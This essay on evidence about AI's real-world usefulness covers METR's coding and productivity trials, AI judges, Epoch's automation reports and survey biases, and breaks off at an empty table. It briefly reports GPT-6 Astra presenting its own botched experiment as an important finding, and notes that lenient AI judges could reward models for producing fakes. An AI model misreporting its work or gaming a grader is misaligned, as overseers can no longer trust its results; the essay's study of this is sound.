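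The evidence for a gap in growth rate, meaning a ratio of test scores to adjusted acceptance that rises over time, is weaker still. Test scores in the sample rose by roughly 28 points a year. If adjusted acceptance had always been about 57% of the test score, it would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly, which is slightly more than the difference METR found. A constant ratio, or gap in level, is therefore enough to fit the data.

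Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when its work was graded by tests and 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers, a ratio that METR puts at roughly 7. If that ratio stayed constant, a forecast of when AI will produce work that people accept would have to add 2.8 doublings. That would push the forecast date back by about ten months at a doubling time of 105 days, or 19 months at 207 days.

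The exact ratio is unreliable because it was about 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 20 for GPT-5, which wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models. SWE-bench tasks also cover too narrow a range of lengths for a precise estimate of the time horizon, and the confidence interval for the difference in doubling times spans more than 13 years.

All five models are now more than a year old, and newer models have improved quickly on at least one test that takes quality into account. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, measures whether solutions to difficult coding tasks meet the standards of production software. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's June 2026 results on the hardest part: 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. Those scores can't be converted into maintainers' acceptance rates, but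 they make it unlikely that code quality stayed the same while test scores rose.

### Using AI to judge the work

Human review is slow and expensive, which gives evaluators a reason to automate it. The Center for AI Safety tried this on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. Its judge was an AI agent that inspected the AI's files and the freelancer's in the relevant software, then gave a verdict. The Center set the judge's strictness using four earlier models, so that it accepted about 3% of their projects, close to the 3.3% that human evaluators had accepted.

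The judge then assessed two models it had not seen. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and the evaluators 8.33%. The judge therefore overestimated the acceptance rates by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3. But it ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

A bathroom redesign shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The judge would have had to open the model and examine its geometry to discover this. Current agents are weak at operating 3D modeling software, so the judge tends to miss the faults that the working agent was least able to avoid.

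The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring absolute ability. However, the judge also overstated the rate of progress. Between the four earlier models and Opus 4.8, the acceptance rate rose 2.5-fold when people judged the work and about sixfold when the automated judge did, or 1.3 doublings versus 2.6. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the judge's verdicts would rank the models correctly but estimate a doubling time half as long as it should be.

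Judges of this kind could also affect how fast the gap closes. AI companies train models partly by rewarding answers that pass automatic checks, which may be why models do better on work that a program can score. METR suggested in 2025 that AI judges could supply rewards for the qualities that tests miss. If they can do so reliably, the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier. But a judge that accepts the fake picture of the bathroom would train a model to produce more fakes.

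### An employer's standard

Code review covers one profession, and freelance projects leave out most of what an employee knows about an organisation. The Epoch Automation Reports test AI on work that Epoch AI's own staff do. They grew out of researcher Anson Ho's three-task trial, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

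Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of Epoch's criteria for an employee's work. Yet Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for revision. They also warn that the score doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

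In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could generate, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1's worst result in graphic design was a chart with far too much information on it, which it produced after seeing many examples of Epoch's style.

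Those two errors would cost an employer very different amounts. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but the flaw in the experiment doesn't show in a well-written summary of its results. A reviewer would find it only by checking the settings or wondering why so many runs came back empty. A criterion-by-criterion score doesn't reflect this difference unless the people who write the criteria anticipate it.

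In the November follow-up, Hong found that their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did not meet the employee standard either.

These results exclude a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed after finding that Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task is reasonable if the aim is to track what AI still can't do, but it creates a selection effect. If a suite drops each task once AI masters it, its results will keep showing that AI can't do the job, however much of the original job AI has taken over. AI can already do some of Epoch's work, but the suite isn't designed to measure how much.

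### Acceptance as a threshold

Hong and colleagues use these results to explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. When AI's work meets 65% of the criteria, someone still has to find and fix every mistake. Once the work reaches the required standard, the employer can hand the task over to AI. On this view, years of steady improvement may have little economic effect, and a further improvement of the same size may then have a large one.

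A simple model gives a sense of how sharp the change could be. Suppose a piece of work has to meet $n$ requirements, and the AI meets each of them with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that the work is acceptable is $q^n$. With ten requirements:

| Requirements met on average | Work acceptable as it stands |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

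The rise from 65% to 80% adds about nine points to the acceptance rate. The next 15 points add 49.

In practice, acceptance rises earlier and more gradually than $q^n$ implies, because successes cluster. Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per APEX-Agents task and passed 24% of the tasks. With about four criteria per task, it would have passed only about 2% if it had met each criterion independently. Presumably a model tends to meet most of a task's criteria when it understands the task, and few when it doesn't.

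Tasks also differ in how far AI is from meeting the standard. At Epoch, AI already meets it for basic charts but not for the design of experiments. The change may be sudden for the person who makes the charts, but an organisation with hundreds of kinds of task would see AI reach the standard on one after another. A sudden change across a whole economy would require many tasks to depend on the same missing ability. Reliable use of graphical software might be one such ability, since it would help with much design, video and architectural work at once.

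Acceptance rates can hide progress. In the SWE-bench study, maintainers accepted almost the same share of changes from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, the least serious reason for rejection that METR recorded.

The threshold argument thus weakens the sceptic's inference from small effects today to distant dates, but it can be used to explain away the absence of large effects in any year. It is of little use in a forecast without a prediction of which tasks will cross the threshold next, and roughly when. The criteria that AI fails, and how seriously it fails them, are a better basis for that prediction than an acceptance rate near zero. A sceptic could fairly ask why two newer models at the top of the benchmark index still had not met Epoch's standard in November, although less than a month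 separates the two reports.

### Rejected work that people can repair

People revise one another's drafts at work all the time, and a draft that needs a few minutes of revision may be nearly as valuable as a finished one. The threshold argument treats such work as worth little because it falls below the standard. METR estimated how long a person would need to make each of the 15 rejected attempts from 2025 mergeable. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the attempts that had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do the tasks from scratch.

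These numbers imply too high an uplift, nearly 1.9, from an agent that never produced acceptable work. The reviewers made their estimates by comparing the agent's code with the human solution, but a developer without that solution would also have to work out what was wrong. In OpenAI's GDPval study, professionals took 27% as long to review a model's output as to do the task. The same proportion here would add 21 minutes and reduce the uplift to about 1.2. Even that may be too high for the tools of the time, because METR's 2025 field trial, which supplied these tasks, found that AI slowed developers down.

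The SWE-bench study also suggests that much of the rejected work needed more than a few minutes of fixing. Maintainers rated how close each change was to being mergeable. The unadjusted figures imply that, of the AI changes that passed the tests, maintainers would have merged about 37% and thought another 20% were at least four fifths of the way there, with the remaining 43% further off. For the human-written changes, the shares were 68%, 17% and 15%. Near misses were therefore about as common for AI as for people, but AI changes fell well short more often.

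A person doesn't have to make the repairs. METR stresses that the agents had no chance to respond to a review, and thinks better prompts could fix many problems with style and project standards. An instruction to add missing documentation takes seconds to write. Such instructions work best for visible faults. They can't fix a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's text limit until somebody notices it, and finding such a mistake is most of the work of fixing it.

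How much repair should count depends on what is being forecast. For a forecast of uplift, the useful measure is the total time people spend instructing the AI and reviewing and repairing its work. The acceptance rate matters only because it affects that total. The Automated Coder milestone is more demanding, because a company that could do without its engineers can't depend on them to repair everything the AI writes.

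But the company would set its own standard for acceptable code, which could be lower than scikit-learn's. Large open-source projects, with their hundreds of contributors, need strict rules on documentation and style, but a script for a single experiment may not. METR also considers whether such rules will matter less once AI does most of the reading and writing of code. It thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because clear and well-tested code becomes more useful as projects grow. If standards do fall, some of the gap between passing tests and gaining acceptance will close without any improvement in the AI.

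## Time savings that people report versus time savings that are measured

Whether an AI speeds up someone's work depends partly on how long they spend instructing it and fixing its output. Researchers can ask people how much time AI saved them, or time the work with and without it. In early 2025, METR did both with the same group of programmers. The programmers thought AI had made them faster, but the timings showed it had made them slower.

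### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

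Fixing the tasks in advance avoids a weakness of studies that count lines of code or completed changes. AI can make code longer, or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces, without anyone getting more done.

The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and logged their time on each. The researchers then fitted the equation

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

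where $T$ is the time a task took, $A$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast adjusts for difficulty, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. The percentage change in time due to AI is $e^{\beta} - 1$.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecasts by economists | −39% |
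| Forecasts by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts | −24% |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

In a later update, METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%. The interval nearly includes zero, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is only moderate. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is stronger, because even at the low end of the interval they were slightly slower with AI, yet they believed it had cut their time by a fifth.

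The developers judged the length of tasks much better than they judged the effect of AI. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. The logged times were also accurate. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings showed a 25% slowdown and the logs showed 24%. So the developers could tell how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken under the other condition.

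### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on types of task they had done before. The projects were large and complex, which made the AI more error-prone. The developers also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why a particular line had to stay for compatibility with old data. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to its code. Finally, the developers were over-optimistic. They were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was helping.

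The researchers found evidence against six explanations, including outdated models and an unfamiliar editor. Cheating was rare. They labelled 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden and found AI use in three.

The evidence on the other nine possible causes was mixed or missing. One is inexperience with Cursor. Results did not improve over a developer's first 50 hours with it, but the one developer with more experience than that was faster with AI. Another is that AI may have led developers to do more than the task required. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, but that difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.16$) and might only reflect wordier code. Developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. With only 16 developers, comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence, and the researchers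 call their analysis of causes speculative.

The paper also lists conclusions that the trial does not support: that AI fails to speed up most developers, or people in other occupations; that later models would slow down the same developers; and that nobody could have got a speed-up from the models of the time by using them better. The results are consistent with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

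The choice of tasks may have made AI look less useful than it was. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back large, open-ended tasks and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. This problem was much worse when METR repeated the trial in late 2025, and METR considers the repeat's results unreliable.

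### History: trials of older tools

Most earlier trials found that AI helped programmers. In a 2023 study, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server, and those with AI finished 56% faster. A 2024 company trial by Paradis and colleagues found a speed-up of 21%, and three field trials by Cui and colleagues found 26% more output on real work. Most of these studies used models weaker than GPT-4. Becker and colleagues argue that a basic web server is an unusually easy task for AI, because its training data probably contain many of them, and that the field trials counted outputs that AI can inflate. The older results don't contradict METR's, because AI may well help more with simple or unfamiliar work than with code the developer has maintained for years.

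### Why people misjudge the time they save

To estimate how much time AI saved them, people have to compare the time they spent with the time they would have needed without it, which they never observe. Nobody in METR's trial did the same task both ways, and few people at work do.

People may also mistake ease for speed. One developer in the trial told the researchers that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed is the only reason.

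Even if developers forgot all the time they spent waiting for the AI, that would explain little of the 39-point gap between what they believed and what the trial measured. Waiting is easy to forget, especially for someone who fills the time with something else, as one developer did with Twitter, but screen recordings show that it took up only about 4% of developers' time when they could use AI.

People take on different tasks when they have AI, which is another problem for surveys of ordinary work. METR's trial mostly avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance.

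### Time saved and value gained

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of three days. The researcher can truthfully report a large time saving. But if the dashboard is only nice to have, nobody would have spent three days on it without AI, and the gain in value is small. METR calls this kind of work a "Cadillac task".

METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift from AI. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people would do their pre-AI work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without it. Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output is, allowing for the change in tasks. If people choose their tasks well, the uplift in value lies between the other two.

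METR's example is an engineer who spends half the day writing documents and half writing code changes. AI makes the code changes $k$ times as fast and has no effect on the documents. If the value of the work is $\sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{code changes}}$, the engineer does best to continue dividing the day equally, and the three kinds of uplift are

$$\text{old tasks: } \frac{2k}{k+1}, \qquad \text{value: } \sqrt{k}, \qquad \text{new tasks: } \frac{k+1}{2}.$$

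METR works out the first two rows of this table, and the same formulas give the third.

| Speed-up on code changes ($k$) | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.50 |

Someone who answers a survey by imagining last week's work without AI is estimating the last column. That estimate overstates the gain in value by only 6% when AI doubles coding speed ($k = 2$), but by 34% when $k$ is 5 and by a factor of 2.3 when $k$ is 20.

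People who use coding agents often do work they would not otherwise do. METR (2026) cites an Anthropic survey in which staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. In METR's analysis of its own staff's work, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample of one employee's code changes.

That analysis tried to avoid self-reports. It used 5,305 records of sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, from seven technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of successful work, and METR divided this by the time the employee had spent. The resulting speedup ranged from 1.5 for one employee to 13 for another, who typically ran more than two agents at once. METR treats these figures as upper limits because they cover only the work for which people chose to use the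 agent. For example, someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and then spends four hours in meetings is 2.5 times as fast over the whole day.

METR also asked several of the staff for their own estimates on a few days, and all were lower than the AI model's. Replacing the person with a model doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model's estimate is also based on a guess about how long the work would have taken.

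Time savings can also understate a gain. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a randomised trial, reported in its *AI and the future of work*, in which 500 people did short office tasks. Those with AI scored 25% higher on quality, but overall showed no statistically significant difference in time taken. A survey that asked only about hours saved would have missed most of that benefit.

### The surveys of 2026

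Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked about speed and value separately. The median reported uplift in speed was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. One of these asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

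Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed meaningfully. METR also examined seven people who had reported a value uplift of 10 or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the gain. The sample is also not representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

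METR's own employees reported lower value gains than any other group. They may be more accurate because they know about the 2025 trial, or they may have over-corrected for it. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

Anthropic's staff have reported the largest increase. A 2025 survey put their uplift at 1.25x. Seven months later, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a technical report published with the model) gave a geometric mean of about 4x, compared with having no AI. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that uplift was doubling roughly every four months, about as fast as METR's time horizons.

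There are good reasons not to take these survey answers at face value. METR describes the later survey as a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's Slack, and Anthropic did not publish the question. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI, in which case their answers would measure uplift on new tasks. If so, and if their work resembled METR's example of documents and code, an answer of 4 would correspond to an uplift in value of 2.6. The uplift in value could be much lower if the extra work was worth little.

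In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a stricter meaning of "4x more productive", under which AI would be as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Greenblatt guesses that the uplift in this sense is about 1.55. An uplift of 4 would have cut Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3, so a forecast depends heavily on how the question is worded.

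Anthropic does not seem to have interpreted the figure that way. It estimated that AI was speeding up its overall progress less than twofold, because research also needs computing power, and that a twofold speedup would require roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of about 5x would be enough. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled came later, in November. Anthropic also investigated early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

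Code output suggests that the true uplift was not close to 1. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies coding agents alone gave researchers an uplift of more than 2, provided that each line is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

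Anthropic also asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises both the sample and the design. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish a respondent who thought the chance was 1% from one who thought it was 45%. In the survey's introduction, Anthropic said it would use the results to help decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic contacted the five people who at first gave higher answers to clarify their views, but not the people who had given the lowest answer. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that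 Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one.

These flaws would make the model look less capable, whereas the errors in METR's trial made AI look more useful. Self-reports from AI companies can therefore be biased in either direction, depending partly on the survey's purpose.

### Does a constant bias leave the trend intact?

A forecaster may not need accurate estimates of the level of uplift. The argument is that extrapolation depends on how fast uplift is growing, which repeated surveys will still show if people always overstate uplift by the same amount.

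In the 2025 trial, developers estimated that their work had taken 80% as long with AI as without it, an uplift of 1.25. The measured figure was 119%, an uplift of 0.84. The error can be expressed as a ratio of 1.49 between the two uplifts, a difference of 0.41 in uplift, or a difference of 39 percentage points in time taken. A forecaster correcting other self-reports could assume that any one of these stays constant, and each assumption leads to a different correction.

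| Reported uplift | Corrected by a constant ratio | Corrected by a constant difference in uplift | Corrected by a constant difference in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR survey, for March 2025) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 2 (METR survey, for March 2026) | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| 2.5 (METR survey, forecast for March 2027) | 1.68 | 2.09 | 1.27 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview) | 2.69 | 3.59 | 1.56 |

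The reported growth rate is accurate only if the ratio of reported to true uplift stays constant. The METR survey's figures rise by 54% from March 2025 to March 2026. If the difference between reported and true uplift stayed constant instead, the true rise would be 79%. If the difference between reported and true time stayed constant, it would be 30%. These corrections are rough because they apply an error in estimates of time to answers about value.

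The trial cannot show which correction is right, because it measures the bias at only one time and in one setting. Showing that the bias is constant would require at least two measurements, and METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with measured effects for the same people and the same outcome.

METR's trend also comes from a single survey. In spring 2026, respondents recalled a figure for the previous year and predicted one for 2027. The recalled figure of 1.3 is close to what the developers in the trial said at the time, which is some evidence that respondents remembered accurately but doesn't show that the original estimates were accurate.

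The bias is likely to grow as AI improves, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up most, which widens the gap between uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. In METR's example, the overstatement grows from 6% to a factor of 2.3. A survey that asks about speed would therefore overstate growth in the value of the work, even if every answer were accurate. Asking about value should reduce this error, although people find those questions harder to answer.

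People may also become worse at estimating how long work takes without AI as they work without it less often. Their unaided skills might decline too, and AI would then appear to save more time partly because they had become slower without it. Logged times, which were accurate in the 2025 trial, are becoming harder to collect. Some developers in METR's later trial had trouble recording their hours because they worked on unrelated things while an agent was running.

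Publicity about the trial could reduce the bias. If METR's staff gave lower answers because they knew about the trial, other people may also become more cautious as they hear about it, and surveys would then understate growth. Changes in sample or wording can shift the results in either direction, which is a particular problem for the rise from 1.25 to 4 at Anthropic.

METR plans to survey the same people again, which would remove the effect of changes in the sample but would not show whether their answers are right. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR suggests turning this hypothetical question into a real one by taking AI away from some respondents for that long, which would come closer to a test. If researchers also measured what those people produced during the month, they would have a second estimate of the bias to compare with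 the one from 2025.

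## How field trials go out of date and whom they represent

A field trial can mislead a forecaster if its participants and tasks differ from the people and work being forecast, or if the AI they used is much weaker than current AI. A larger and more varied sample would reduce the mismatch in people and tasks, but it takes longer to recruit, so the AI is older by the time the results appear. METR ran into both problems when it repeated its 2025 trial.

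### The age of a result

Suppose a trial takes a year from start to publication. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that year, so the trial describes AI with one eighth the horizon of the newest systems. In general, if the delay is $L$ months and the doubling time is $D$ months, the newest systems have a horizon $2^{L/D}$ times as long as that of the AI in the trial.

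METR published its first trial faster than that, in July 2025, using data collected from February to June. But anyone who applies the result in December 2026 is using data at least 18 months old, which makes the factor about 23. Measured horizons grew at least this fast. According to METR figures cited by the blogger Dubach, they rose twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, and Claude Opus 4.6.

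Uplift changes much less than the horizon does. The tasks in METR's first trial averaged two hours. On METR's logistic curve, with an 80% horizon one fifth of the 50% horizon, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon succeeds on 36% of two-hour tasks, and a model with an eight-hour 50% horizon succeeds on 77%. With the speed-up formula and relative checking time from OpenAI's GDPval study, those success rates imply uplifts of 1.1 and 2.0. If the horizon grew eightfold in a year, a year-old trial would then understate current uplift by a factor of about 1.8. Both uplift estimates are too high, since METR measured 0.84 where the formula gives 1.1, but their ratio gives a rough idea of how much to correct an old trial's result.

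The AI can also change during a trial. The participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* could not remember using agents at the start, and found that models released later needed far less guidance. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. The specialists described nine difficulties, and the researchers classed only changes to the AI during a trial as specific to language models. One specialist, who was planning a cybersecurity trial, noticed that the same model had begun refusing more requests after an unannounced update. If an update reaches all participants at once, the trial measures the average effect of a changing product, but if some participants get it before others, the comparison between them may no longer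 be fair.

People also get better at using AI, and AI features spread into the ordinary software that the comparison group uses. Measured uplift could stay flat while AI improves, because work "without AI" now includes some AI. Paskov and colleagues' own evidence has also aged, since the interviews took place in July and August 2025 and the current version of the paper is from May 2026.

An old trial is still useful if the forecaster compares it with benchmarks from the same period. The slowdown METR measured is evidence of how AI with a one-hour time horizon affected experienced developers' speed in early 2025. Comparing it with a 2026 horizon makes the gap between benchmarks and real work look much wider than anyone has measured.

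### METR's repeat in late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, working on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Some of the new recruits' projects were smaller, newer and less mature. METR assigned tasks at random, as in the first trial.

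| | Returning developers (10) | New developers (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in task time with AI allowed | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Equivalent uplift | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| Interval for uplift | 0.92 to 1.61 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

METR (2026) reports these results as speedups of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means the work took less time.

Both intervals are consistent with no effect. The two groups differ by only about one standard error, so there is little reason to think that returning developers gained more. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger. The returning developers' uplift is 45% higher than the 0.84 measured in early 2025, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. But only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and they may not be typical.

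METR is more confident about the result in its *Progress Report* (2026), where it says newer models cause "material acceleration", than in its fuller account, where it calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. Its belief in a larger speedup is based partly on conversations with participants, a form of self-report that its first trial had shown to be unreliable. One timeline model nevertheless uses the 1.04 figure as a lower bound on uplift.

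### How missing tasks lower the estimate

METR thinks the measured effect is probably a lower bound, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

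In a hypothetical example of this selection effect, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 4% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 16.2 hours with it, an uplift of 1.24. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI helps most, the trial measures an uplift of only 1.04 on the remaining eight.

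The table extends the example to other cases, assuming in each a measured time saving of 4% on the submitted tasks. The shares are of working time, counted as the hours the tasks would take without AI.

| Share of work withheld | True uplift if AI does withheld work 2× as fast | 5× as fast | 10× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| 40% | 1.29 | 1.52 | 1.62 |

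Even if AI did the withheld work instantly, that work would have to make up 65% of the total for the true uplift to reach 3, the median speedup in METR's 2026 survey. That sounds like far too much, but a single long task can account for it. Suppose a developer submits five two-hour tasks and withholds one like the 20-hour task above. The withheld task is two thirds of the work, and the true uplift is 2.6. (METR's regression gives every task equal weight, so it would report only about 1.5 even if the developer had submitted all six.)

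METR knows how many developers withheld tasks, but not how much work they withheld. It thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but it also thinks the missing people include the most active users of AI.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the increase in selection, but a developer who dislikes working without AI has less reason to do so for a third of the money. The pay cut may therefore explain some of the rise in refusals, which makes the rise weaker evidence that AI had become more useful.

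Other problems arose after developers had submitted their tasks. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining times without AI are too short, and the estimate of uplift is too low. When developers ran several agents at once, logging all the time until an agent finished would make AI look too slow, while logging only the minutes they spent attending to it could make it look too fast. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

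The case for a lower bound is stronger for speed than for value, because the withheld 20-hour task may not be worth 20 hours of work. METR (2026) notes in its survey report that the tasks in both trials were probably a mix of those people would choose to do with AI and those they would choose to do without it, so the results are hard to interpret as uplift on either set.

### Variation between tasks and developers

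If AI speeds up some submitted tasks much more than others, it is more plausible that the withheld tasks would have changed the result. The blogger TFD (2026) looked for such variation in the data METR released, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

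Developers' expectations thus pointed in the right direction, but high expectations did not correspond to large savings. This weakens the case that selection hid a large effect. If the withheld tasks resembled the submitted tasks with high expected savings, even withholding 40% of all work would have lowered the uplift only from 1.09 to 1.06. For METR's view to hold, the withheld tasks must have been much more extreme than the submitted ones. The 20-hour task suggests that some were, but the trial has no data on them.

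TFD also fitted a model that lets the effect of AI vary between developers. The most helped developer had an estimated time saving of 25%, an uplift of 1.33. To adjust roughly for selection, TFD assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the sample and resembled the most helped ones in it. This gave a saving of about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25.

That figure fills in the missing data with the upper end of what the trial observed, so it is not a correction in the usual sense, as TFD acknowledges. Half is a high estimate of how much was missing, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. But the missing tasks could also have had much larger savings than any in the sample. TFD gives no confidence intervals, and it uses the one-hour cut-off partly because higher thresholds produced larger differences.

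### Whose uplift a trial measures

Even without refusals, a trial's results would apply only to the kind of people it recruited. The developers in METR's repeat had a median of ten years' experience and worked on open-source projects. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) contrasts METR's first result with the earlier company trials by Cui and colleagues, which covered 4,867 developers. In those trials, junior developers got most of the 26% average gain, and senior developers who knew their code got little or none. On this evidence, the company trials and METR's disagree less than their averages suggest.

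Experience doesn't always have that effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites more recent evidence that the gains went mostly to experienced developers. Directing an agent and checking its work may take more expertise than accepting autocomplete suggestions. If so, a finding about who benefits can also go out of date, and a forecaster can't simply reweight an old trial's results to match a new population.

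Studies are even harder to combine because they measure outcomes differently. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using about five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity, but that no simple claim holds in every context.

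Researchers usually recruit whoever is available. In the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median sample was 110 people, and most researchers found participants through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. One specialist studying legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

The relevant population depends on the forecast. For the Automated Coder milestone, it is the engineers at a leading AI company, who have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. They probably resemble the developers who refused to join METR's trial more than those who took part, so METR's estimate is likely too low for them. A forecast of AI's effect on the whole economy covers many people who use AI less than METR's volunteers do, and for them the estimate could be too high.

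### Replacement designs

METR listed six ways to continue measuring productivity, including surveys and tests of AI agents working alone. A specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggested using the staggered roll-outs that companies often choose when introducing new tools. Each design avoids some of the problems of the 2025 trials but has drawbacks of its own.

| Design | Problem it reduces | What it gives up |
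|---|---|---|
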